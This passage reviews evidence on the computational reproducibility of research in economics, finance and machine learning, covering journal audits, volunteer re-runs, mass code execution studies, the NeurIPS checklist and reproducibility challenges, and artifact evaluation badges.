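Fišar and colleagues set out to compare the packages' output with the published results, which the in-house team at *Management Science* had not done. They invited all 9,762 people who had reviewed for the journal in the previous five years, and advertised on professional mailing lists. The 733 volunteers spent more than 6,500 hours on the work, and the median volunteer spent four hours.

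Of the 489 packages to be tested, 447 came from papers under the journal's 2019 disclosure policy. Authors had voluntarily shared the other 42 before the policy, out of 334 papers for which they could have done so. The organisers matched each package to reviewers who knew the field and the software, and told them to use only the package and not contact the authors. The reviewers reported on 459 packages.

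Under the policy, reviewers fully or largely reproduced 95% of the papers for which they could get the data and run the software. "Largely" allowed small differences that didn't change the paper's conclusions. The American Economic Association's lab, which expects a match to the last decimal, would presumably have sent back some of these papers' replication packages.

Reviewers could not get all the data for 29% of the papers, and for another 1% they could not meet the software or hardware requirements. Counting these papers as failures lowers the rate from 95% to 68%. The lower rate partly reflects the reviewers' own access, since some of the missing datasets were in commercial databases that a reader at a subscribing university could have used. The 95% rate is more useful for judging whether authors' code does what they claim, while the 68% rate is more useful for estimating how many of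 the journal's papers an ordinary colleague can check.

Data access also explains most of the differences between fields. The rate ranged from 42% to 100% across the journal's 14 departments. All papers based on laboratory or online experiments included their data, whereas many in finance and marketing relied on data that the authors had bought or had promised a company not to share. Some authors with private data supplied log files, the saved output of their own runs. For 60% of the papers that reviewers could not verify, the logs were consistent with the published results, although relying on them means trusting the authors' record of what happened.

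Two reviewers tested the same package in 294 cases, which gives a rare measure of how reliable their verdicts are. They agreed 86% of the time on whether the paper had at least largely reproduced. When they disagreed, Fišar and colleagues used the more favourable report, reasoning that a reviewer is unlikely to get the paper's exact numbers by mistake. Using the less favourable report lowers the reproduction rate from 95% to 91%, a much smaller effect than that of the choice of denominator.

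### Recent papers in leading journals

The Institute for Replication organises volunteers to re-run and re-analyse papers. Its study *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* covers 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. All 12 journals require authors to post data and code, and at nine of them someone also re-runs the code before publication. Most of the volunteer teams chose a paper from a short list, and the Institute warns that the sample is highly selective and the results may be an upper bound.

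The teams reproduced the published results in 85% of cases. They could start from the analysis data if the authors had not posted the raw data, and they did not count a wrong file path or a missing software package as a failure. The other 15% may be more surprising, since most of these journals had already re-run their papers. One possible reason is that a data editor sometimes sees data that the public cannot get, so a package that worked for the journal's checker would be incomplete for outside volunteers.

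A second project, with some of the same researchers, found a far lower rate. *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis* (Brodeur, Sung and colleagues, 2025) collected results from a public website where students and other researchers record their attempts to reproduce papers. Of 330 economics papers, about 30% were reproducible from either the raw data or the analysis data if every result that people examined had to be reproducible. The rate was 38% if only the best result for each paper counted.

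Much of the contrast comes from papers with no usable package, which count as failures in the low estimate and are almost entirely absent from the high one. The website records such a paper as an abandoned attempt and gives it a low score. Excluding these attempts raises the strict rate from 30% to 69% and the lenient rate from 38% to 84%, about the same as the Institute's 85%. Of the 175 abandoned attempts, 165 came from the Institute, which had been searching leading journals for papers to re-run and gave the website a list of those without public materials.

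Unlike the other audits, the Institute's study also included robustness checks. Among 2,695 comparisons in which the original estimate was statistically significant, 72% of the new estimates were also significant and in the same direction.

An estimate "survives" in this sense if it remains statistically significant, even if its size changes a good deal. In the job-training paper, adding schooling reduced the coefficient from 1,200 dollars to 700. If 700 is still significantly different from zero, the result survives, even though the effect has shrunk by more than 40%. An estimate whose p-value goes from 0.04 to 0.06 fails, although its size may hardly have changed. The sizes held up better than the 72% might suggest, as the median new estimate was 99% of the published one.

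After a change of control variables, 78% of estimates remained significant, compared with 64% after a change in the sample and 45% after a change in how the outcome was defined, though the last figure rests on only 96 comparisons. The losses were spread across papers. On average, a paper lost significance in 29% of its tests, and only three papers lost it in all of them. More experienced programmers tended to find lower robustness, so a different set of volunteers might have found a different figure.

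The 85% and the 72% are therefore not directly comparable, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of estimates. A data editor who wanted to improve the second would need to do much more than run the code.

### Whether enforcement raised the rates

Reproduction attempts succeeded more often in the recent audits, and over the same period many journals adopted disclosure policies and appointed data editors. This does not show that the policies caused the improvement, because researchers' habits were changing anyway and journals with strict policies differ in other ways from those without them.

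A sharing policy achieves little if nobody enforces it. In the supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, lead author Abel Brodeur describes checking 75 articles from 2022 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, where sharing was mandatory. Of these, 47 had no replication package, or only a promise to share one on request. When he wrote to the authors, seven supplied one. Some had never heard of the policy. A few said they had sent their files to the journal and were surprised to learn that it had not posted them.

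Chang and Li reproduced a larger share of papers from journals that required files than from journals that did not, even though enforcement was weak. Excluding papers with confidential data, they obtained files for 83% of papers in the first group and 42% in the second. They reproduced 23 of 39 papers (59%) in the first group and 6 of 28 (21%) in the second. Most of this gap arose because files were missing more often in the second group. When they had the files, they reproduced 23 of 29 papers in the first group and 6 of 11 in the second, though eleven papers are too few to support much of a conclusion.

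*Management Science* allows a clearer comparison because its policy began on a known date and the same reviewers tested papers from before and after that date. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Fišar and colleagues report.

| Papers counted | Before the policy | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All papers in the study | 22 of 332 (7%) | 283 of 419 (68%) |
| Papers with a package | 22 of 40 (55%) | 283 of 419 (68%) |
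| Papers with a package that reviewers could get the data and software for | 22 of 29 (76%) | 283 of 297 (95%) |

The top row shows a rise of 61 percentage points. If the policy had made everyone send a package, but the packages had been no better than the voluntary ones, the rate would have gone from 7% to 55%. About 48 of the 61 points therefore come from the increase in packages alone. The remaining 12 or so come from a higher success rate per package, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.109). The bottom row, where data access no longer matters, shows a statistically significant improvement of 19 points, but the earlier rate is based on only 29 papers.

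Fišar and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the policy. Attitudes to sharing may have changed between the two periods, and old code is more likely to break on new software. Both would make the policy look more effective than it was. The selection of volunteers in the earlier period probably makes it look less effective. More than half of the voluntary packages came from behavioural economics, where researchers often run experiments and can share the data, and none came from finance. These packages should therefore have been easier to reproduce, but they still did worse.

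The increase in packages, though, is hard to explain by anything other than the policy. Only 12% of authors shared their files before the policy made a package a condition of publication, even if some authors could still leave out their data. A slow change in attitudes would not produce such a jump. The policy also did not merely move files to the journal from elsewhere. Fišar and colleagues searched authors' websites and public repositories for the files of a random 50 of the 292 earlier papers without a package, and found nothing.

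The Institute for Replication measured how often papers had replication packages over a longer period. Its researchers randomly selected ten empirical papers a year from each of 12 journals and looked for a replication folder. They found one for 59% of papers in 2014 and about 90% in 2021–2023. Data editors cannot explain all of this increase, because the share had already reached 70% in 2015 and the American Economic Association appointed Vilhuber only in 2018. But at the journals that introduced a data editor during the period, much of the improvement came within the first year. A general trend would be unlikely to speed up at each journal just as it appointed an editor. Journals may have tightened their rules at the same time, so the improvement could be due to the rules, the editors or both. The researchers also checked only whether a folder and its contents existed, not whether the code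 worked.

Miske and colleagues compared journals with different policies, and their results also suggest that reproduction depends on whether data is supplied. Authors' data was available for 16% of papers in journals with no sharing policy, 66% in those that required both data and code, and 87.5% in those that required only data. In journals that also checked reproducibility before publication, it was available for every paper. Of the papers that the analysts tested, 40% were precisely reproduced in journals without a policy, compared with between 65% and 72% in the three other groups.

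The journals that ran checks had the lowest rate of the three, at 65%. This is weak evidence against checking, because only two of the 62 journals ran checks in 2018, the last year of the sample. Differences between fields may also confound the comparison with journals that had no policy. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of these policies, compared with 7% of the journals in other fields. Economists may produce more reproducible papers because of their journals' rules, or because they learn to write code in graduate school. Miske and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

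They also found that newer papers in these journals were more likely to have data and code available, but no more likely to be reproduced when analysts tested them. Between 2009 and 2018, the correlation between year of publication and at least approximate reproduction was 0.007. This counts against a general improvement in code, although the number of tests in each year was small, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement.

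It is still unclear how much reproducibility improves when a journal runs the code as well as collecting it. Herbert and colleagues fully reproduced 45% of the articles they attempted at a journal that collected packages without systematically running them. The Institute reproduced 85% at journals that mostly did run them. But Herbert's checkers were undergraduates trying to reproduce whole papers, while the Institute's were mainly graduate students and researchers testing selected claims. Some improvement is almost guaranteed when a journal withholds publication until the code works, because the code must then have worked at least once. The *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* appears in both studies, so a fairer test would have the same people re-run its papers from before and after the Association began checking them in 2019.

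Authors also have little incentive to make their papers reproducible unless they are required to. Herbert and colleagues found no evidence that reproducible papers attract more citations. Chang and Li found that the papers they could reproduce tended to be cited more, but this may be because prominent authors have more help with their files. Either way, an author who spends a week tidying code does all the work, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

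A journal could run an experiment to find out what re-running packages adds to a completeness check. If it had more packages than it could verify, as *Management Science* did in 2025, it could choose at random which to re-run before publication, publish the others after only a completeness check, and have an outside team test all of them a few years later. The two groups would then have about the same mix of fields, authors and years, unlike the groups in any comparison made so far.

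## Why re-runs fail and what a successful one can miss

A re-run can stop because data or code is missing, because the checker cannot rebuild the software the authors used, or because the program crashes. A re-run that finishes may still produce different numbers. A checker who never gets the data learns nothing about whether the published number is right, while one who gets 900 dollars where the paper has 1,200 knows that something is wrong, although not yet what.

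Most failures are the less informative kind. Reviewers did not reproduce 136 of the papers under the *Management Science* policy. Fišar and colleagues went through the reports on these papers and noted the main reasons, sometimes more than one per paper.

| Reason | Share of the 136 papers |
|---|---|
| Reviewer could not get all the data | 88% |
| Code or functions missing | 13% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 7% |
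| Errors the reviewer could not fix | 5% |
| Results partly different from the paper | 4% |
| Running time, complexity or software installation | 3% |

Only five or six papers failed mainly because the numbers were different.

### Missing data and missing code

Data are usually missing for legal or commercial reasons, which tidier code would not fix. Missing code is probably more often an oversight, and it tends to come from the early stages of a project. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, the Institute for Replication's study, nearly all the packages had the cleaned data and the code for the paper's results, but only about 30% also had the raw data and the cleaning code. Re-runs of the other packages have to start from the cleaned data. If the job-training paper's cleaning code had dropped the wrong workers from the survey, such a re-run would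 not show it.

Some authors supply no code. Fišar and colleagues report that Gertler, Galiani and Romero, after excluding papers with restricted data, found code for 72% of their 203 studies, and that it ran without errors in only 40% of attempts.

Code can also disappear after publication. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, followed links from biomedical papers to GitHub in 2021 and found that 49 repositories were gone. Two years later all 49 were still gone, and the total had risen to 122, partly because the search covered more than twice as many papers. This supports Vilhuber's rule against using GitHub as an archive.

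### Software that no longer fits together

Most research code relies on libraries, which are collections of functions that other people write, share and keep changing. A script written in 2016 would have used the versions available then. Someone who installs the same libraries today will normally get the latest versions, in which a function may have been renamed or removed. If the script calls that function, it will crash even though its own code hasn't changed.

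Three teams have automatically executed code in bulk to measure how often it still runs. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, collected 9,078 files in the statistics language R from 2,109 replication packages on Harvard's Dataverse archive. They tried three versions of R, allowed up to an hour per file, and counted a file as a success if it finished under any version. Of the files that either finished or crashed, 25% finished.

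They then applied simple automatic repairs, which removed folder addresses that existed only on the author's computer, standardised the text encoding and installed libraries the code needed. The success rate rose to 40%. (The paper's abstract gives failure rates of 74% before the repairs and 56% after, but its counts come to 75% and 60%.) The repairs eliminated every error from the command that sets the working folder, but many files that got past one error hit another, sometimes because of an incompatible library version. Only two packages used renv, a tool that records the exact version of each library.

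The other two teams ran Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, code and the code's output. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, tried to run 863,878 notebooks from GitHub, whether or not they were linked to a publication. Samuel and Mietchen adapted the method for 15,817 notebooks linked to biomedical papers. The shares below are calculated from the two teams' counts.

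| What happened | GitHub notebooks | Biomedical notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries would not install | 8.7% | 34.3% |
| Code stopped at a missing library | 29.2% | 41.7% |
| Code could not find a file | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| Code crashed for another reason | 24.2% | 8.0% |
| Code finished, with different output | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| Code finished, with the same output | 4.0% | 5.6% |

The columns fall slightly short of 100% because some notebooks ended in other ways, such as exceeding the time limit.

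Library problems stopped about 38% of the GitHub notebooks and 76% of the biomedical ones. The share of GitHub notebooks with installation failures is low only because most came without a list of libraries to install, and Pimentel and colleagues gave those a standard bundle of scientific libraries. When authors had supplied a list, installation failed 63% of the time. Some lists pointed to files no longer available, contained mistakes or contradictions, or assumed that the user had already installed something else.

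Even the lists that installed were often incomplete. Notebooks with a list that installed stopped at a missing library 45% of the time, compared with 31% for notebooks that got the standard bundle. An author would not notice that her list left out a library, because it is already on her own computer.

Code may fail to find a file because the authors left the data out, or because the code points to a folder on an author's laptop even though the data is in the package. A person could fix the second problem in a minute, but an automatic run counts it as a failure. Most of the other crashes on GitHub came from code that used an undefined name, perhaps sometimes because the automatic run executed the blocks of code in an order the author did not intend.

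A crash ends the run, so these studies record only the first problem in each notebook that crashed. A notebook that stopped at a missing library might have printed the wrong numbers even with the library installed. Of the notebooks that finished, 27% of the biomedical ones and 83% of the GitHub ones gave different output. Some of these differences may be trivial, such as a printed date, but running to the end does not guarantee the same answer.

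### When the code runs and the number changes

The best evidence on this kind of failure comes from the 1,008 finance tests, in which every research team had used the same data. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2022) found that re-running the teams' code reproduced only 52% of their answers exactly. Re-runs succeeded less often when the code was more complex, when the question was more technical, and when a team's answer was far from those of the other teams. So the surprising results, which a reader would most want to check, were also harder to reproduce.

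Teams that had better coding skills or put in more effort did better. Seniority and peer reviewers' ratings made no apparent difference. The researchers were strongly overconfident that others could reproduce their work. A journal therefore can't replace the re-run with authors' assurances that their code works or with referees' opinions of the paper.

An unset random seed can change a number without any error message. Suppose that in the job-training paper, 1,000 workers took the course and 1,000 did not, and that 100 in each group left the earnings question blank. The authors' program fills each gap with the earnings of a randomly chosen worker from the same group. They forgot to set the seed, so every run chooses different workers.

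If earnings within each group have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, the average of 100 random picks has a standard deviation of 10,000/√100 = 1,000 dollars. The picks make up a tenth of the group, so the group's average has a standard deviation of 100 dollars across runs. The coefficient b is roughly the difference between the two groups' averages, so its standard deviation is √(100² + 100²), or about 141 dollars. The paper reports a b of 1,200, but a re-run could easily print 1,050 or 1,400 and finish without a warning.

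Setting the random seed would make the result 1,200 every time. But 1,200 would be no better supported than 1,050, since another seed would have given another number. An author could try twenty seeds and keep the result she liked best, and the package would still pass a data editor's check. It would be better to repeat the random step many times and report the average.

In a notebook, the author can run blocks of code separately and in any order, which can also change the result. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of a block that adds 1 to a counter that starts at zero. The author runs it twice, so the saved notebook shows 2, but someone who runs the whole notebook once from the top gets 1. If the block had adjusted earnings for inflation, the author would have adjusted them twice.

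Software changes can have the same effect. Trisovic and colleagues compared the output of three packages that had run without errors with the original results. In one, some decimals differed, possibly because a library was not available for that version of R. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports a more serious case, in which a team ran the analysis on another version of the software and both the size and the significance of the estimates changed noticeably.

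### How the definition of failure changes the rate

The Institute for Replication's teams reached their 85% success rate after repairing problems such as broken file paths and missing packages. The mass executions counted every crash as a failure, and at most a quarter of files finished without repairs. Part of this gap comes from the material, since the Institute tested recent papers from leading journals and Pimentel and colleagues tested almost anything on GitHub. The effect of how success is defined is easier to see when researchers apply two definitions to the same attempts.

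Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, asked 85 teams to reproduce the results of a single study on immigration and policy preferences. Teams that received the original code agreed with the study on the sign of the result and whether it was statistically significant in 95.7% of cases, but matched only 76.9% of results to the second decimal place. For teams that worked from a written description, the figures were 89.3% and 48.1%.

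| Study | Looser definition of success | Stricter definition of success |
|---|---|---|
| Trisovic and colleagues, R files | 40%, after automatic repairs | 25%, as deposited |
| Pérignon and colleagues, finance tests | 63%, allowing small differences | 52%, exact match |
| Breznau and colleagues, teams with code | 95.7%, same sign and significance | 76.9%, match to the second decimal |

Trisovic and colleagues also left out files that ran out of time, about half of the total, because some might have finished eventually. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate for files as deposited from 25% to 12%. Their definition of success is also generous, because it includes any file that finishes, regardless of its output.

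Published failure rates for the finance experiment differ. Menkveld (2023), in *Reproducible Science*, gives 29.1%, but in the paper he co-authored, 48% of the tests did not match exactly. About 37% would still fail if small differences were allowed, so he must have reached 29.1% by counting in some other way.

A strict definition of reproducibility, which counts a broken file path as a failure, makes sense before publication, when the authors can still fix the path. Using that definition to judge whether published findings are right makes the literature look worse than it is. Likewise, an outsider's failure to install an AI developer's evaluation harness is not evidence that the score is wrong.

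### Invented or badly collected data

A re-run starts from the data file, so it cannot reveal how the data were produced. If the job-training researchers had invented 500 of their 2,000 workers, the program would still print 1,200. It would also print 1,200 if an interviewer had recorded some people's monthly earnings as yearly. Posting the data helps a little, because others can check it for odd patterns, and Fišar and colleagues argue that this gives authors less incentive to falsify it.

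Partly in response to this problem, Management Science now requires authors to disclose information about their data at submission. They fill in a project page on the website AsCollected and give the journal the link. According to the journal's *AsCollected.org Author Instructions*, this applies to submissions that use data, code, experiments, surveys or simulations. The page records where the data came from, how the researchers obtained them, and who handled them and when. The journal wants to make individual authors accountable and give them credit for their work. It also expects the record to help expose misconduct and honest mistakes, and to encourage independent review of the code.

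Slides from the Wharton Credibility Lab make the case for requiring this from everyone by comparing it to a workplace where people keep their office doors open. Most people have nothing to hide, but a rule for everyone also covers the few who might misbehave, without casting suspicion on the rest. The slides' plan for *Psychological Science* was narrower and covered only submissions whose authors do not share their data.

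AsCollected is still the authors' own account, and the policy doesn't require anyone to check it. A fabricator can lie on the form, but she has to give specifics, such as who collected the data and when, which a co-author or a university investigator could compare with emails or a survey company's invoices. An author who handled the data alone also has to say so, so an investigator would know where to start. It is too early to know whether this will deter anyone. Checking the original records would be a stronger test, and in 2025 Management Science said it had begun exploring how to verify source data in experimental studies.

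### Code that does not match the paper

Data editors usually lack the capacity or expertise to check that the code follows the method the paper describes (Li 2025, *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*). That is how the job-training program that left out age could pass their check.

Such errors are common even in leading journals. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* found coding errors in about 25% of studies, not counting broken paths and missing packages. Some studies duplicated large numbers of observations, some mislabelled who received the treatment, and some used a different estimator from the one named in the paper. In total, 15% of results did not reproduce. Even if all of those came from papers with coding errors, roughly one paper in ten would have reproduced despite containing an error.

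The supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports that, after discussion, no authors still disputed that the errors existed, although some disagreed about how much they mattered. The true share of papers with errors is probably higher than 25%, because the teams may have missed some errors and could not inspect data-cleaning code that the authors had not posted.

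Rewriting the analysis from scratch is a better test, since a second programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake. The Institute's teams did this in different software 23 times and found major differences in three studies and minor ones in ten. Rewriting is also much more work. The teams spent an average of 13 days on each paper, including robustness checks, while the median volunteer at *Management Science* spent four hours on a re-run.

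### Results the authors left out

Suppose the training course had no effect, and the authors tested 20 unrelated outcomes, such as earnings, health and hours worked. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If one outcome is significant, they can write a paper about it alone and deposit only the code for that result. The re-run then succeeds, but the data editor doesn't learn that they tested 19 other outcomes.

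The published record shows signs of this kind of selection. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* found a cluster of published test statistics just past the threshold for significance that was absent from the re-analyses. Authors may have searched for significant results, or journals may have turned down papers without them. Re-running the published code cannot detect either. Researchers can guard against some of this selection by registering their planned analysis before they see the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper.

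An AI developer could likewise test a model with several prompts and harness settings and report only the highest score. An outsider who re-graded the stored answers would get the same score. Re-running the model on the same questions would tend to give a lower score if luck had raised the reported one, but it would not reveal which settings the developer had tried and dropped.

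## Checklists and reproduction challenges in machine learning

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which leave much less time than journals for checking code. Conferences take place on fixed dates, whereas a journal can hold a paper until its code works. NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, received 6,743 papers in 2019 and accepted about 1,400, more than three times as many as the American Economic Association's lab handles in a year. Authors all submitted in May and had to send their final versions by 27 October.

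The experiments can also be expensive to repeat. Researchers typically train a model on example data and test it on data it has not seen, and training a large model can take hardware that few universities own. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, point out that reviewers often lack the time or computing power to repeat experiments, and that many leading results depend on company resources that most researchers cannot use. The big conferences have therefore mostly asked authors to describe their experiments in more detail and left it to volunteers to try to reproduce them.

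### Code, a checklist and a challenge

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a code-sharing policy, a compulsory checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

The code policy covered papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. NeurIPS expected their authors to share code but did not require it, and wanted it only with the final version, after review. Authors could submit a rewritten program instead of the one they had run, so a check that produces the reported result doesn't show that the original program did. They could also submit code that would not run without something they couldn't release, such as private data.

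Even so, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. It is unclear how much of this rise came from the policy, because there was no comparison group. ICML, the second-largest machine learning conference, reached 67% in the same year with its own policy, also without a comparison group. More recently, Hicsonmez and colleagues studied papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, and found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025.

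NeurIPS reviewers reported that authors had provided code in 5,298 cases. Reviewers looked at the code in 2,255 of those, and it helped in 1,315, about a quarter of the cases with code. In another 3,881 cases, a reviewer had no code and wished for some. NeurIPS did not ask anyone to run the code, which is a much stronger check than looking at it.

The checklist had 17 items, and authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each. One item covered hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts to new examples. Authors had to say what range they had considered and how they had picked the best settings. If they tried a hundred settings for their own method and only three for the older method they compared it with, their own would look better than it is. Pineau and colleagues cite studies in which new methods were often no better than old ones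 after a more thorough search of the settings.

Other items covered the number of runs and the error bars. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a model's score changes from run to run. If two equally good methods each have a score with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. With one run each, one method will beat the other by a point or more about 48% of the time. Yet authors marked error bars as not applicable in 36% of submissions, although only 9% gave theory as their main subject.

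Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to do better in review, but that could be because careful authors write better papers. Pineau and colleagues found no firm evidence that any of the three measures had improved the research.

### What authors have to answer today

The present checklist, introduced in 2021, takes some of its wording from the earlier reproducibility checklist and adds questions inspired by work on ethics and responsible AI (NeurIPS, 2021). The 2026 version has 16 questions, and a paper submitted without it faces rejection before review. Authors must now justify each answer in a sentence or two. About a third of the questions concern experiments: whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce the main results, whether the data and code are open, and whether the paper reports settings, error bars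 and computing resources.

NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to share code when a main contribution depends on an experiment. Reviewers cannot reject a paper just because it has no code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. All authors must still offer some reasonable way to reproduce their results. If they used a closed model, they can restrict access to it, for example to registered users, but other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

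The guidance on computing resources can also point to results that authors left out, which re-running the deposited code cannot detect. Authors should disclose whether the whole project took more computing than the experiments in the paper, for instance because some experiments failed. If a project used ten times the computing of its published experiments, readers can tell that there were many other runs, but not what the results were.

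Some of the rules make the answers less informative. "N/A" can mean that a question is not applicable or that the information is not available, so readers have to work out which from the justification. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, which gives authors less reason to lie but also less reason to fix the problem. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS invites reviewers to use the checklist but does not require them to read the supplementary material, where authors normally put their code, so a paper can pass review without anyone opening its code.

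### Rebuilding 255 papers without their code

Some people objected to the 2019 code policy, arguing that rerunning the authors' code repeats their mistakes and that it would be better to write a new program from the paper's description. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported the results of trying this for 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote all the programs himself over six years. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing it himself, and any by authors he knew well.

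A paper passed if Raff could confirm at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about large speedups, so if a paper reported that its method was 700 times faster and his version was 300 times faster, he counted the claim as confirmed. By these rules he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper to see which were associated with successful reproduction. The strongest predictor was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had fully implemented it. He reproduced every paper he had to read only once. This measure is partly circular, because he would have kept rereading a paper he couldn't get to work.

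Some of the other predictors were more objective. Raff was more likely to reproduce papers that specified their hyperparameters, had more tables or had fewer equations per page. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. Naming the hardware made no significant difference, and neither did the year of publication. His results therefore support the checklist's question about hyperparameters more strongly than its question about computing resources, though a checker still needs to know the hardware to decide whether a re-run is affordable.

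He also found no significant difference between papers with released code and those without. He deliberately didn't use the code, so this suggests only that authors who share code do not describe their methods noticeably better. Code may still help a checker. In the study by Miske and colleagues, analysts with the authors' data reproduced results precisely much more often when they also had the code.

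Help from the authors made a very large difference. The last row below is calculated from Raff's totals.

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff wrote and they replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| Raff wrote and they did not reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| No contact | 205 | 139 (68%) |

Raff often wrote to authors because something in the paper was unclear, so the first two rows probably contain harder papers than the third. That makes the 85% more impressive. But Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors who knew their results could be reproduced may have been more willing to answer. If so, the replies explain only part of the gap. Journals with a data editor avoid the problem of silent authors, because authors have to answer the editor to get their paper published.

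The 63.5% figure is a limited guide to how often papers in the field fail to reproduce. One person made all the attempts and chose papers that interested him, including well-known methods that he could also look up in lecture notes. He spent four and a half years, on and off, on one paper before he succeeded, so he might have reproduced some of the others with more time. He rarely suspected that a result was false. The papers also predate today's large language models.

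### From coursework to a conference track

Joelle Pineau launched the first Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2018. ICLR posts submissions online during review, so students in graduate courses could try to reproduce one as a final project and raise any problems with its authors on the same website. Participants signed up to reproduce 123 papers that year and 90 the next.

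Participants in the 2019 NeurIPS challenge claimed 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and reviewers assessed 84 reports. The organisers started the challenge just after the deadline for final versions so that participants could use any code the authors had shared. Because volunteers chose the papers, the results are not an estimate of the conference's overall failure rate. Pineau and colleagues decided against a simple reproducibility score because most of the reports were too nuanced for one.

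Machine learning rewards new methods, so a researcher who spends months reproducing someone else's paper gets little credit for it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how the challenge's organisers tried to change this. They first published selected reports in ReScience, a journal for reproductions, and in 2023 moved to the more prestigious *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). In 2025 they held their own conference at Princeton, and in 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS.

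TMLR does most of the reviewing for the new track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires the journal to accept a paper and certify it as a reproducibility study first. A committee then checks only that the paper suits the track. TMLR accepts submissions all year, so its reviewers can ask for revisions without a conference deadline. The papers count as TMLR publications and do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. They must examine work published since 2025 and may report a confirmation or a failure. Even in this track, sharing code is strongly recommended but not required.

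NeurIPS set 7 October 2026 as the date for telling authors whether they had a place at the December conference in Sydney. Papers that TMLR certified earlier in the year give an idea of the candidates, though certification does not guarantee selection. They include *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, listed in May (TMLR, 2026), and *Towards Representation Backdoor on CLIP via Concept Confusion*, listed in June (TMLR, 2026). Neither appears from its title to be a plain re-run. The organisers say that the most insightful entries have always tested a paper's claims in new settings, which makes them closer to replications or robustness checks. As the challenge has gained prestige, it has moved away from the simpler question of whether a published number can be reproduced.

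### Badges for tested code

Conferences on computer systems have come closer to what a data editor does. In artifact evaluation, a committee tests the code and data behind papers, usually before publication, and awards badges to those that pass. An artifact is any digital object that authors made for the study or produced in it, such as a program, script or dataset. At EuroSys, one of these conferences, authors can write an appendix that links each claim to an experiment and gives the expected output and the estimated resources needed. In 2008, before the badges existed, the database conference SIGMOD was already testing whether experiments could be repeated.

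López-Moreno and colleagues list the ACM's badges, which some of its conferences and journals have awarded since 2017.

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The files are in a permanent archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The files are complete, documented and usable |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The files are also well structured and easy to reuse |
| Results Reproduced | Another team got the results with the authors' files |
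| Results Replicated | Another team got the results without the authors' files |

Only the last two certify anything about the results. An "Artifacts Available" badge means that readers can get a paper's files, but the paper's numbers may still be wrong. EuroSys, like Vilhuber, does not accept GitHub as an archive.

Authors usually take part voluntarily, so a reader can't tell whether a paper without a badge failed the test or was never submitted for one. Authors also have limited reason to apply. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study in which artifact evaluation did not generally make papers more visible, though papers with the "Available" badge were more likely to keep their files accessible in the long term. They propose letting any independent researcher submit a verification report after publication. If reviewers approved the report, the journal or proceedings would add a badge to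 the original paper, with a limit of two badges per paper. This would help with papers whose authors never apply, but it would again depend on volunteers.

### What an author's word is worth

The main objection to the NeurIPS checklist is that authors fill it in themselves and nobody has to test their answers. An author can answer "yes" to the question about error bars and still leave them out of some tables. Pineau and colleagues listed the accuracy of the answers as an open question. They came closest to measuring it for code. About 40% of authors said at submission that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For the rest, either the authors were wrong or the reviewers missed a link.

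An experiment at NeurIPS 2024 shows that checking the answers against the paper alone can be of little help. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. For each question, the model was given the author's answer, the justification and the text of the paper, and assessed whether anything needed improvement. Only the authors saw its comments. Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, and 70% of the 63 who completed surveys before and after using it said it was useful. But in every submission it flagged at least 8 of the 15 questions as needing improvement, and 20 of the 52 survey responses that described problems cited inaccuracy.

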